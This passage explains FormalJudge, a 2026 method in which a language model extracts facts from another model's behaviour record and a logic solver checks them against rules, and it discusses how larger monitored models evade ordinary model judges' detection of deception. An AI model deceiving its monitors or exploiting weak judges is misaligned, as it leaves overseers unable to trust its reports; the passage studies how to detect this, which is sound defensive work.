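Formal checks rely less on the judge's ability. In *FormalJudge* (2026), a language model extracts individual facts from a record of another model's behaviour, and a logic solver checks whether those facts together break a rule. Ordinary model judges detected deception less accurately as the models they monitored grew larger. With the solver, accuracy stayed above 90%, even when a 7-billion-parameter judge monitored a 72-billion-parameter model.

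For the payment system, a rule that the program must never change a balance after releasing the lock would catch the flaw, however ordinary the code looked. The small model would still have to extract the facts correctly, and someone would have to think of the rule first. Programmers understand locks well enough to come up with such a rule, but this is much harder for a superhuman model's advice on how to run an economy, for example, because people may not know which rule the advice should satisfy.
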